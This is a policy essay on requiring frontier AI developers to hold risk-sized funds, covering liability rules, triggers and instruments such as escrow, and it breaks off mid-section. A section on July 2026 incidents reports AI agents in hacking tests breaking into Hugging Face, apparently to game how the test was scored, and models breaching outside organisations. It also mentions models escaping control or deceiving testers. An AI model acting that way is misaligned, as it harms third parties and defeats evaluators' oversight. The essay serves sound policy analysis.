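# Requiring AI developers to hold loss-absorbing funds sized to their assessed risk

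## Why a developer might have to set money aside, and how banks do it

A financial assurance rule for artificial intelligence would require the companies that build the most capable AI systems ("frontier developers") to arrange in advance to pay for harm those systems might do. Financial assurance is money, or a third party's binding promise of money, that a firm must have in place before it causes harm. Operators of mines, hazardous waste sites and nuclear plants are already subject to such rules. The version discussed here also borrows from banking. The amount a developer must have in place (the "required amount") would rise with the probability and size of harm stated in its own assessment (the "reported risk").

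The case for requiring AI developers to set money aside starts from a gap in the law of damages. A court can order a company to pay for harm, which gives the company a reason to be careful, but the company can't pay more than it has.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could award, so the threat of those damages does not fully deter it. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm treats the accident as he would a $30,000 accident, since that is the most he can lose.

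Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a system with a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. A safety programme costing $1 billion a year would halve that chance, cutting expected harm from $5 billion a year to $2.5 billion. Society would therefore gain $2.5 billion a year for $1 billion spent. But the owners can lose at most $50 billion, so the programme would reduce their own expected loss by only half a percent of that, or $0.25 billion a year. They would spend four dollars for each dollar of benefit to themselves, so they would decline if money were their only motive.

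In Shavell's model, x is what the firm spends on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident (which falls as x rises), h is the harm and y is the firm's assets. Society does best when the firm picks x to minimise x + p(x)h, but a firm whose assets are less than the harm minimises x + p(x)y. An extra dollar of care is worthwhile for society if it cuts the probability by at least 1/h, but for the firm only if it cuts the probability by at least 1/y. If y is $50 billion and h is $500 billion, the owners will buy a safety measure only if each dollar cuts the probability by at least ten times as much as it must to be worthwhile for society.

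The shortfall also distorts the decision whether to build the system at all, because the owners count only $0.5 billion of the $5 billion in expected harm that society bears each year. It discourages voluntary insurance too, because full cover at a fair price would cost the developer $5 billion a year, and $4.5 billion of that would pay for harm its owners would not otherwise bear.

These figures assume strict liability, under which a developer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it skipped precautions the court thinks it should have taken, so taking the precaution removes all of its liability instead of half. Shavell shows that the problem is milder under negligence. In the example, the owners would fund the programme once they had $100 billion at stake under negligence, compared with $200 billion under strict liability. With $50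 billion at stake, they would refuse under either rule.

Even a developer much larger than the one in the example might be unable to pay for a catastrophe it caused. In autumn 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to a Common Dreams opinion article, *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, which cites The New York Times. On paper, a company of that size would pay for the safety programme without any new rule. But a valuation is what buyers will give for future profits, and a catastrophe that led to a $500 billion judgment would probably destroy much of it. Anthropic has also reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over ten years, about 80% of it non-cancellable, and in a bankruptcy those suppliers could compete with victims for whatever remained. Harms can also exceed $500 billion. Friedman (2025),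 in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and suggests that someone might use an AI system to deploy a worse virus.

The Common Dreams article objects that insurance, bonds and capital requirements all assume a harm that "can be paid for after the fact", which human extinction is not. This is right about compensation and mostly right about deterrence, since owners who would die in the catastrophe already stand to lose everything. Financial assurance is useful for harms that a developer could not pay for unaided but that can still be paid for.

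In Shavell's model, compulsory insurance within that range makes a firm face the full expected harm through its premium, but the firm takes proper care only if the insurer can observe that care and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer can't, full cover removes the firm's last financial reason for care, and the firm takes none. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $200 million of its own and a compulsory $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. The utility might skip safety inspections that it would have paid for if its own $200 million had been at risk.

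Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, studied a rule that bars anyone with less than a set sum from a dangerous activity. The rule keeps out the people with the least to lose, who would also take the least care. It also keeps out some people whose activity is worth its risks, so the best minimum in his model is lower than the full harm an accident would cause. Those who remain take as much care as before, because their assets have not changed.

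The individuals in Shavell's model have fixed assets, but companies can raise more. He notes a 1995 model by Pitchford in which owners respond to an asset requirement by putting more capital into the firm, which then takes more care. An AI developer with willing investors looks more like Pitchford's firm. If it moves $50 billion it already has into a locked account, the firm can no longer spend the money before it is needed, but its owners have no more at stake than before. Their stake rises only if the firm raises new money, and in the strict-liability example it would need $150 billion.

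Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, gives another reason for financial assurance, one that applies even when a developer could pay damages. The most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, and a remote prospect of ruin does little to restrain them. An insurance premium replaces that uncertain future cost with one they must pay now, however low they think the risk is.

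### The everyday forms

US hazardous waste law requires financial assurance, which means that operators of waste sites must prove they can pay to close the site safely and to compensate people injured by an accidental release. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Financial Assurance Requirements for Hazardous Waste Treatment, Storage and Disposal Facilities* describes the accepted forms of assurance.

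- With a trust fund, the operator pays money over a period of years into a fund reserved for the purpose; an escrow account is similar, with a third party holding the money until agreed conditions release it.
- With a surety bond, a surety company promises to pay, or to do the work itself, if the operator does not.
- With a letter of credit, a bank or similar institution gives an irrevocable promise to pay up to a stated sum.
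- With insurance, an insurer takes on the cost in return for premiums.
- With a corporate guarantee, a parent or other related company promises to pay.
- With a financial test, the operator shows from its accounts that it is rich enough to need none of the above.

The financial test is assurance in name only, since no money moves and no third party promises any.

The law sets these sums in two ways. For closing a waste site, the operator estimates what an outside contractor would charge for the work and updates the estimate each year. For accidents, the rules set fixed minimums, such as $1 million per sudden accident and $2 million a year in total, and require no assessment of risk. A catastrophe from an AI system is more like the accident case, because it isn't a job that a contractor could price.

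### How bank capital works

Unlike hazardous waste law, banking rules set a required amount that rises and falls with risk. Banks meet this requirement with loss-absorbing capital, which is funding, such as shares or certain bonds, whose holders lose their money before other claimants do.

Suppose a bank lends $100 to a business. The regulator gives each type of asset a risk weight, a percentage that reflects how risky it is, and requires capital equal to a set share of the weighted total. With a risk weight of 100% and a ratio of 8%, the bank must fund the loan with at least $8 of equity, meaning its shareholders' money. With a risk weight of 50%, the loan counts as only $50, and the bank needs $4. (The US rule, in the copy on CustomsMobile, sets total capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets and common equity at 4.5%, and some of the rest may be long-term debt, so the all-equity version simplifies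 a little.)

The bank raises that $8 from shareholders, takes another $92 from depositors, and lends out the whole $100, so the $8 does not sit in a vault. If the borrower repays only $95, the shareholders lose $5 and the depositors lose nothing. If the borrower repays $90, the shareholders lose all $8 and the bank is $2 short of what it owes depositors. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, warns that it is misleading to speak of banks "holding" capital, because capital is a source of funding and not an asset. Another Bank of England explainer, *What is capital?*, nonetheless says that banks "set aside" a percentage of their assets.

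The primer also distinguishes expected losses, which a bank can cover through the interest it charges, from unexpected losses, which capital covers. A bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five to default can break even by charging a little over 5% interest. Unexpected losses arise in years when many borrowers default at once, and those years are by nature hard to predict.

Governments require banks to hold capital because they are themselves exposed to bank losses. They insure deposits, lend to banks in trouble, and sometimes rescue them. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) explains that capital makes a bank's owners bear losses before the public does. The same primer describes how risk weights can be wrong. Before 2008, banks bought highly rated mortgage securities partly because these paid more than other assets with the same risk weight,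 and the securities then lost far more than anyone had allowed for.

US regulators therefore add a leverage ratio, which requires banks to hold capital equal to a minimum share of their total assets, regardless of risk. At 4%, a bank would need $4 of capital behind the $100 loan even if the risk weight fell to 20%, where the risk formula alone would require $1.60. The leverage ratio is a floor, a minimum that no risk assessment can lower. However, when the floor is the higher of the two requirements, cutting risk no longer reduces the capital a bank needs.

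The analogy between banks and AI developers fails because harm from an AI system falls on outsiders. When a bank makes a bad loan, its own assets shrink, and its capital automatically absorbs the loss in the accounts. A developer could fund itself entirely with shares, which in banking terms is a capital ratio of 100%, and still have nothing to pay victims with if it has spent the money on training runs and data centres. A rule about how a developer funds itself would therefore have to come with a rule about how much it holds in cash or in assets it can quickly turn into cash.

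An internal model is a bank's own statistical method for estimating its potential losses, which it may use to calculate its required capital if its supervisor approves. Instead of looking up a loan's risk weight in the regulator's table, the bank supplies the probability that the borrower defaults within a year, the share of the loan it would then lose, and the amount outstanding. A formula in the international rules converts these into capital meant to cover losses in all but one year in a thousand. That threshold is a tail quantile, the loss exceeded in only a stated small share of years. The advantage of internal models is that a bank knows its borrowers better than a regulator can, but lower estimates also reduce its required capital, and researchers have found signs that some banks understate theirs. From outside, it is hard to tell understatement from a real fall in risk. Average risk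 weights at UK banks have fallen by 7½ percentage points since the start of 2016, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* attributes the fall to changes in what the banks hold and how risky it is. Supervisors can at least test a bank's model against long records of defaults, whereas AI developers have no such record for $500 billion accidents.

Bail-in debt consists of bonds that the authorities write off or turn into shares when the issuer fails or hits a set trigger. It is meant to let a large bank fail without shutting down or needing taxpayers' money. Suppose the bank above had raised $8 from shareholders, $10 from bail-in bonds and $82 from depositors, and then lost $12. The shareholders lose their $8. The authorities write off $4 of the bonds and convert the other $6 into shares, which leaves a bank with $88 of assets, $82 of deposits and $6 of new equity. The depositors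 lose nothing, and the bank stays open. Because bondholders can lose money this way, they have a reason to watch the bank's risks and to charge more interest when those risks rise. But conversion cancels debt without bringing in cash, so it would help the victims of an AI accident only by reducing the number of creditors with a claim on whatever the developer still had.

### From waste sites and banks to AI

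Environmental law has used bonds and trust funds for decades, and the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, issued its first capital standard in 1988 and a more elaborate one in 2004. The AI proposals began with a third model, nuclear power. In 2024 Trout proposed that frontier developers carry compulsory insurance against catastrophes, with their liability capped like that of nuclear operators. In July 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued for regulating large developers rather than individual models, as financial and insurance law does. They did not propose a capital rule, but such a rule would have to apply to a company. Friedman's scheme, from the same month, would have all frontier developers jointly cover damages that one of them could not pay, with each developer's share based on its risk, much as US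 deposit insurance charges banks. In December Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, narrowed the insurance idea to catastrophic risks and a single specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own together. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks.) Others would copy the Basel ratio, with a reserve that grows with a model's capability and shrinks as the evidence of its safety improves. By autumn 2026 the Common Dreams article was asking Congress for "financial backstops" before AI companies sell shares to the public.

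No US jurisdiction appears to have required AI developers to hold loss-absorbing funds as of November 2026. *United States*, an overview by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists state duties to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and, in Illinois from 2028, undergo yearly audits, but no duty to post a bond or hold capital. The federal bills have not yet passed. *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) describes two from July 2026, one on transparency, independent evaluation and incident reports, and one on the ability to shut systems down. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would let the Department of Commerce ask a judge to halt a model that poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes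 Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), mentions no requirement that the developer show it could pay that amount. The evidence outside the United States is thinner. No rule requiring such funds is publicly known in the European Union, the United Kingdom or China, but one may exist.

A California act already requires the state's largest AI developers to report on catastrophic risk, but it imposes no cost on those that report a high risk. Since January 2026 they have had to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). A developer that fails to publish or report what the act requires, or makes materially false statements about its compliance, risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.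 The safety programme in the example costs a thousand times that amount each year.

Such a rule would make a developer's costs depend on the risk it reports. Suppose the law required $50 billion from a developer that reports a 1% yearly chance of the $500 billion harm, and $25 billion from one that reports 0.5%. Suppose too that the carrying cost, meaning the yearly cost of keeping the money in place minus what it earns, were 4% of the required amount. Halving the risk from 1% would then save the developer $1 billion a year, enough to pay for the safety programme that its owners turned down. Writing 0.5% in the assessment instead of 1%, without reducing the risk, would save the same amount and cost almost nothing. Would a charge on reported risk make developers more honest about danger, or less? And how large a charge is feasible, when $50 billion is only a tenth of the harm and already equals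 the developer's entire value?

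## Decide which losses count and what releases the money

Setting money aside deters a developer only if it can lose the money. If a developer keeps $50 billion in escrow and no victim can win a claim, it will eventually get the money back whatever its systems do. So lawmakers have to settle who can claim, for which harms and on what proof before they work out how much to require.

### Someone must be able to win a claim

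Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance without liability will not make AI companies pay for the harm they cause (*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments on a state policy report). A company that never expects to pay damages has no reason to insure against them. Making the insurance compulsory doesn't help, because an insurer that expects no claims has no reason to charge a dangerous developer more than a safe one.

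Their argument applies less neatly when a regulator sets the amount. In the earlier example, a developer that halved its reported risk saved $1 billion a year in carrying cost, and it would save that even if no victim could ever collect. But the rule would then tax what the developer writes in its assessment, and actual harm would cost it nothing extra. Weil and Arnold consider a tax on AI risk impractical because they think nobody can measure the risk in advance. Liability avoids this problem because a court can measure the harm after it happens. A fund sized to assessed risk still faces it, because the fund needs an estimate beforehand as well as a claim that victims can win.

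A legislature could let victims collect from the fund without suing, regardless of who was at fault, as workers' compensation does for injuries at work. But most of the AI proposals rely on the courts, where the liability rule determines how much of the fund is at risk.

### Strict liability or a shield

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill that the campaigning non-profit wrote for any US state to adopt. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. A developer could not defend itself by showing that the AI model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, a victim could collect the whole judgment from any one of them, which would then have to recover the others' shares. Contracts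 that push the cost onto customers would be void.

The main argument for strict liability here is that evidence is hard to obtain. The Future of Life Institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), points out that the records of design, training and safety decisions are held by a few companies and closed to outsiders. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that this opacity makes it hard to establish who is liable when harm occurs.

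Strict liability, however, requires a larger fund than negligence to get the same care. In the earlier example, owners needed twice as much at stake under strict liability before they would fund the safety programme. The smaller fund is enough under negligence only if a court can tell whether the developer took the precaution. Outsiders usually can't tell, which favours strict liability with a larger fund.

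Illinois considered the opposite approach in Senate Bill 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly, provided it published and followed a safety protocol and published a transparency report when it released the model. The bill defined critical harms as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. A careless developer that met these conditions could therefore owe $900 million for an accident that caused $900 million of property damage, but nothing for one that caused $2 billion. Such a liability shield would make a catastrophe fund useless by removing liability for the losses the fund is meant to pay.

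In a Daily Line report on a hearing, Cutinello described the bill as an OpenAI initiative. Anthropic opposed the bill in April 2026, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Fortune, 2026). In May, an OpenAI representative told the Illinois Senate in writing that the company did not support the liability shield and had said nothing about it when testifying in support of the rest of the bill (reprinted in Miller, *It's just a bill*, 2026). The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

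In July, the governor of Illinois instead signed a law based on safety frameworks and outside audits. According to Capitol News Illinois, only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $3 million per violation, and lawmakers added an amendment stating that the law creates no way for private citizens to sue, so victims cannot use it to claim compensation. No legislature appears to have introduced the Future of Life Institute's bill either.

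That leaves victims with ordinary negligence and product liability law, and courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court let a product claim against a chatbot developer proceed. Congress could expand or limit developers' liability. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Four months earlier, she and a Republican colleague had released another draft, which would bar state laws "targeting artificial intelligence model development" (Insurance Journal, 2026). A developer might argue that such a law blocks a state's strict liability act or a state rule requiring a fund. Congress could prevent this with a savings clause, which would state that the federal law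 does not override state claims.

### Three layers of harm

Even with clear liability, the same fund should not pay for everything. It helps to divide harms by who could pay for them.

Routine claims are those a developer can pay from its revenue or ordinary insurance. In November 2025, seven families sued AI developers, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. However grave such cases are, a company worth $50 billion can pay the damages. If developers could also use the catastrophe fund for these claims, part of it might already be spent when a catastrophe happened.

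The fund is for payable catastrophes, which are harms too large for the developer to pay for alone but small enough for money set aside in advance to cover. An AI-run cyberattack that damages a power grid could be one.

No fund can pay for every harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, described three kinds of unpayable harm in an interview with Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*: human extinction, disruption so severe that courts stop working, and losses too big for any company or insurer to pay, such as a million deaths. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh regulations. At that value, a million deaths would be a $10 trillion loss, or 200 times the value of the developer in the example.

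The line between payable and unpayable harm depends on how much insurance developers can buy. Weil would have courts start with a low limit and raise it when a developer proves it can buy more coverage. If a developer showed it could buy a $100 billion policy, harms up to $100 billion would count as payable.

Lawmakers can borrow from several definitions to separate routine claims from catastrophes the fund would pay for. The table adds Anthropic's draft federal bill, as Baker Botts summarised it, and the California bill, as Kiowa County Press described it before it passed.

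| Text | People harmed | Damage | Other conditions | What the threshold does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute model bill | 100 killed, or 500 substantially injured | Over $1 billion of property in 12 months | Significant disruption of critical infrastructure also counts, at any cost | Makes the developer strictly liable |
| Illinois SB 3444 | 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion of property | Harm must come through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through conduct by the model alone that would be a crime if a human did it | Shields the developer |
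| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | Risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape | Lets a judge halt the model |
| California bill before passage | 50 or more killed | Over $1 billion | None reported | Requires a safety plan |

The texts all use $1 billion, but none bases that figure on the point at which a developer runs out of money. A developer worth $50 billion could pay a $1 billion judgment, and one worth $2 trillion could pay it easily. It would make more sense for the fund's cover to start at an amount based on what each developer can pay unaided.

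A threshold that switches liability on or off also treats similar accidents differently. Under the model bill, a $1.1 billion accident brings strict liability, but a $0.9 billion accident does not unless it meets one of the other tests. Because the bill adds up property damage over twelve months, a company harmed in January might not know until December whether it has a strict liability claim. Adding up the damage is still worthwhile because a single flaw could cause thousands of small losses that would otherwise pass as routine. A deductible would avoid the abrupt change at the threshold. If cover started at $1 billion, the developer would pay the first $1 billion of a $1.2 billion loss and the fund would pay the other $0.2 billion.

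The kind of loss matters as well as its size. An attack that froze bank payments for a week could cost businesses many billions in lost trade while damaging almost no property. The model bill would probably count the attack as disruption of critical infrastructure. SB 3444 has no clause covering such disruption, so a court would have to decide whether lost trade is damage to "rights in property".

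### The harms no fund can pay for

Many people want a special rule for frontier AI because it could cause harms that no fund could pay for. A critic could fairly say that a rule requiring funds therefore addresses the wrong harms. The rule's defenders have two replies.

A charge based only on payable harm could plausibly reduce unpayable harm too, because precautions overlap. A developer that isolates its agents properly to avoid a payable cyberattack also makes an unpayable loss of control less likely. But this works only when the reduction in payable harm is enough to justify the precaution. Suppose a developer bears the full cost of payable harm and is considering two measures that each cost $1 billion a year. Tighter isolation would cut expected payable harm by $2.5 billion a year, so the developer buys it, and any reduction in extinction risk is an added benefit. Research into whether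 a much more capable model would deceive its testers would cut expected payable harm by $0.4 billion and expected unpayable harm by $20 billion. The developer turns it down, although society would benefit far more from it. The charge could even make things worse if the developer moved its safety staff from the research to the isolation work.

Weil's reply is punitive damages, which a court awards on top of the victim's actual loss. When a system does some payable harm in a way that could have gone much worse, he would have the developer pay for the larger risk it took as well. The award would be the expected unpayable harm, spread over the cases that reach court:

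D = (p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …) / n

Here each p is the chance, at deployment, of one kind of unpayable harm, h is the size of that harm, and n is the expected number of payable cases from the deployment. Each award must be larger when n is smaller, because the developer will pay less often.

Weil imagines a deployment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of wiping out humanity. The expected deaths are 100 from the first risk and about 8,000 from the second, counting only people now alive. At $10 million a life, the total is $81 billion. The award would equal that total if the deployment were sure to produce one payable case, but it would have to be $810 billion if the chance of producing one were only one in ten.

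Either sum would bankrupt the $50 billion developer, so the judgment-proof problem recurs even in near misses that did little damage. Punitive damages on this scale would need a large fund to cover them, which is a reason to adopt punitive damages and the fund requirement together.

Weil accepts that juries would arrive at rough numbers after hearing rival experts, and he thinks this is tolerable as long as they don't err systematically in one direction. But even unbiased errors don't cancel out when the developer's money is limited. Suppose a jury is equally likely to award $21 billion or $141 billion, which averages to the correct $81 billion. A developer with $50 billion would pay either $21 billion or $50 billion, an average of $35.5 billion.

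The law is a bigger obstacle for now. As Weil told Filan, US courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution's due process clause limits how large they can be relative to the victim's actual loss. If a near miss did $20 million of damage and a court allowed punitive damages of nine times that, the award would be $180 million, about 0.2% of what the formula requires. A legislature could relax the recklessness requirement but not the constitutional limit.

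Punitive damages also require a near miss that harms someone who sues. A developer whose first serious failure was the extinction event would never pay them. For now, then, overlapping precautions are the better of the two replies, but they leave out measures that reduce only the risk of unpayable losses, which direct safety rules would have to require.

### What releases the money

The trigger is the event or finding that releases the money. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), an article proposing catastrophe bonds for AI developers, compares three kinds of trigger.

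A court award is the most accurate trigger for payment, because a court examines what caused the harm and how much each victim lost. But victims of a large accident may wait years for one. Both sides can dispute everything the liability rule requires victims to prove, which under negligence includes the developer's conduct. Strict liability requires proof only of cause and loss, but even those could be hard to prove if an attacker had used several companies' models.

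A parametric trigger releases the money when a specified, measurable event occurs. The article's example is an AI system autonomously gaining access to resources above a set threshold. Payment can follow within days, and there is little to dispute if the measurement is clear. But it is hard to choose an event that reliably indicates catastrophe. A system could pass the threshold and hurt nobody, or help someone make a biological weapon without gaining access to anything. The event also doesn't identify the victims or their losses, so somebody must still decide who is paid and how much. And if the measurement comes from the developer's own logs, the developer has a reason to keep poor logs, because it stands to lose billions.

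An industry-wide trigger releases the money when total losses from all developers' AI pass a set level. Nobody has to prove whose model did the damage, but someone still has to decide which losses AI caused, which could be contentious for something like a wave of fraud. This would probably be faster than going to court but slower than a trigger based on a measured event, because the losses must be counted first. Its main weakness is that it reduces each developer's incentive to prevent harm. If five developers shared losses equally, one that caused $10 billion of harm would pay only $2 billion. AI Frontiers suggests offsetting this by charging riskier developers more in advance, which would make the scheme depend on risk assessments again.

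The article also suggests a combination in which a measured event moves money into escrow and a court later decides who receives it. This suits assurance that might disappear during a lawsuit, such as a bond that is about to mature or cash that the developer could still spend. It adds little where the money is already locked in a trust, and it doesn't help victims who need money in the first month unless the law allows part-payments before judgment.

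### Misuse, released weights and late claims

Many of the catastrophes people worry about involve a customer who deliberately uses a model to do harm. Suppose a terrorist with no money worth suing for uses one to make a pathogen that kills 200 people. Under the model bill, the developer would pay even though someone else committed the crime. Under SB 3444, which covered harm that a model "materially enabled", no one would pay if the developer had met the conditions. A developer's fund therefore matters most to victims in cases of misuse. Developers can't control every customer, which is the objection to making them pay, but they do control who gets access, what the model refuses to do and how closely they watch for abuse.

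Trout would go further and make the developer the only party that victims could sue for a covered event, as nuclear law does with plant operators. This would reduce insurers' total exposure, because they would not be covering the developer, the software firm and the hospital for the same accident. It would also give the developer's customers less reason to be careful, but Trout argues that customers can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous. A federal bill from 2025, the AI LEAD Act, would shift some liability to developers in a similar way. Companies that deploy AI systems could be liable for misusing or modifying them, but could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A well-funded developer would therefore face claims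 that its customers might otherwise have had to pay.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run or alter it. They then can't monitor how people use it or take it back. The model bill would make such a developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm within five years of release. Strict liability is meant to avoid arguments about the developer's conduct, but deciding what was foreseeable would bring some of them back. The five-year period also affects the size of the fund. If a developer released one model a year and the rule required $10 billion for each, it would have to hold $50 billion by the fifth year. In the sixth year, it would no longer have to hold money for the first model, although copies of that model's weights would still be in circulation.

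Other harms take years to appear, such as those caused by a flaw that an AI system writes into widely used software. The model bill gives victims six years to sue from the date they discovered the injury, or should have. If a developer releases weights in January 2027, a harm could occur in December 2031, be discovered in 2033 and reach court in 2039, twelve years after the release. The developer might no longer exist by then. So the rule has to specify whether each year's money covers harm done in that year, whenever the claim arrives, or only claims made in that year. The first option is better for victims, but the money has to stay in place long after the developer has retired the model.

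### The break-ins disclosed in July 2026

Two incidents from summer 2026 show how these definitions would work. In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, which seemed mainly an attempt to understand how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026).

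Hugging Face, the three organisations and the owners of the 15 systems bore the losses, which would have been mostly the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. Baker Botts concluded in November that no incident disclosed by the leading developers had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion of damage. So neither break-in would meet the model bill's definition of catastrophic harm, unless a court found that it had significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Neither would have qualified for the Illinois shield, and in both cases the victims would have had to rely on ordinary law.

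If a court award were required to release the money, Hugging Face would first have to sue and win. If it proved a loss of $20 million, OpenAI could pay that from its revenue, and a fund with a $1 billion deductible would pay nothing. A bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would make such a claim easier. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards on agents they knew, or had reason to know, could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. A company running a hacking test could hardly deny that it knew, so the dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable.

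A measured event defined as unauthorised access to outside computers would have released money in both cases. With a fixed payment of $1 billion, Hugging Face would have received 50 times its supposed loss. In Anthropic's case, the first break-in happened in April but the public learned of it at the end of July, so the money might have been released three months late, or never if Anthropic had kept quiet. A trigger set at billions of dollars in industry-wide losses would have released nothing in either case.

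Trout's definition fits these incidents better than the statutory definitions do, because it covers events that "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses as well as those that did. If the Hugging Face break-in qualified, Hugging Face could recover its $20 million from OpenAI's insurer without proving carelessness. Lawyers would dispute whether the break-in met the "easily" test. OpenAI could argue that the agents were only trying to understand a scoring system, and Hugging Face could reply that hundreds of agents attacking together might have done far worse with a different aim. Weil's punitive damages would depend on the same argument, and Hugging Face would also have to show malice or recklessness.

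A measured event may work better as a reason to raise the required amount than as a reason to pay it out. If an escape from a test environment raised a developer's requirement from $25 billion to $50 billion, the developer would pay an extra $1 billion a year at a 4% carrying cost, and nobody would need to find a victim or prove a loss. The developer would still save $1 billion a year by hiding the escape.

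## Choose the instrument: escrow, surety bond, insurance, equity, bail-in debt or catastrophe bond

A trigger can release money only if the money still exists on the day of the accident, which depends on the instrument the rule accepts. To compare the instruments, suppose the rule requires $25 billion from the $50 billion developer in the earlier example, and the developer's system then causes $500 billion of harm.

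### Shares

A rule copied directly from banking would require the developer to fund itself with at least $25 billion of shares. If the rule counted shares at their market value, the developer would already comply without raising or setting aside any money.

Equity protects a bank's depositors because the bank's losses arise on its own assets. After an AI accident, the developer's assets may at first be intact, but outsiders have a $500 billion claim against it. Equity helps them only if they can claim the assets behind it and those assets still have value.

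Suppose the developer also owes $30 billion to lenders who hold its data centres as security, and $20 billion to suppliers and ordinary bondholders. Together with the $50 billion of shares, this values the business at $100 billion. After the accident, regulators order the model offline, customers leave, and the chips and buildings sell for $40 billion. In a US bankruptcy, the secured lenders take their $30 billion first. Accident victims normally rank alongside suppliers and ordinary bondholders, so they share the remaining $10 billion in proportion to their claims. The victims receive $9.6 billion, or about two cents for each dollar of harm.

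The shareholders have lost all $50 billion, as bank capital rules are designed to ensure, but very little of it reached the victims because the accident ended the profits that gave the shares their value. Less debt would have left more for the victims, who would have received the full $40 billion from the sale if shareholders had funded the whole $100 billion.

The developer can't solve this by placing its own shares in a trust for victims. If the price fell 95%, $25 billion of shares would sell for only $1.25 billion. Shares in rival developers would be safer, but a serious accident would probably lower their value too. The developer also couldn't sell new shares after an accident, because creditors rank ahead of shareholders and the buyers' money would go towards the $500 billion bill.

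### Escrow in safe assets

With escrow, the developer hands $25 billion to a trustee, who keeps it in short-term US Treasury bills and pays the interest to the developer. When the trigger is met, the trustee sells the bills and pays the victims. The price of a Treasury bill doesn't depend on the developer's prospects, so the fund should still be worth about $25 billion after the accident. If shareholders had funded the escrow with new money, victims would receive the $25 billion plus another $9.6 billion from the bankruptcy.

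The trustee must not buy AI shares, data-centre loans or anything else that would lose value if the developer got into trouble. If the money sits in an account in the developer's own name, a bankruptcy court will probably share it among all the creditors. An irrevocable trust for victims generally keeps the money from those creditors, except for any surplus due back to the developer.

With escrow, shareholders bear the loss, since the money was theirs. Escrow gives nobody new a reason to monitor the developer, because the trustee only checks whether the conditions for payment are met. But it stops owners from taking the money out before an accident. Shavell notes that people can shield their assets from liability, which a developer could do by paying dividends or moving cash to a sister company.

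BP agreed to set up its fund in June 2010, two months after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded. Under a deal with the White House, it would pay $20 billion into a trust for people, businesses and public bodies harmed by the spill. It planned to pay $5 billion a year from 2010 to 2013 and pledged American assets as security. It cancelled three quarterly dividends and sold oil fields to raise cash. Its share price roughly halved, but the company survived, finished paying into the trust in 2012, and eventually spent more than $60 billion on the spill.

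Even a rich AI developer might be unable to wait until after an accident to fund a trust, as BP did. BP's other wells kept producing oil that customers still wanted, and rivals were willing to buy its fields. An AI developer earns most of its money from a few closely related models, which regulators might take offline after a catastrophe. It would also be selling its chips just as demand for them fell. The trust also required BP's agreement. US law capped an offshore operator's liability for economic damage at $75 million, apart from clean-up costs, and BP said it would not rely on the cap. A developer facing ruin might refuse to make similar concessions.

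### A surety's or bank's promise

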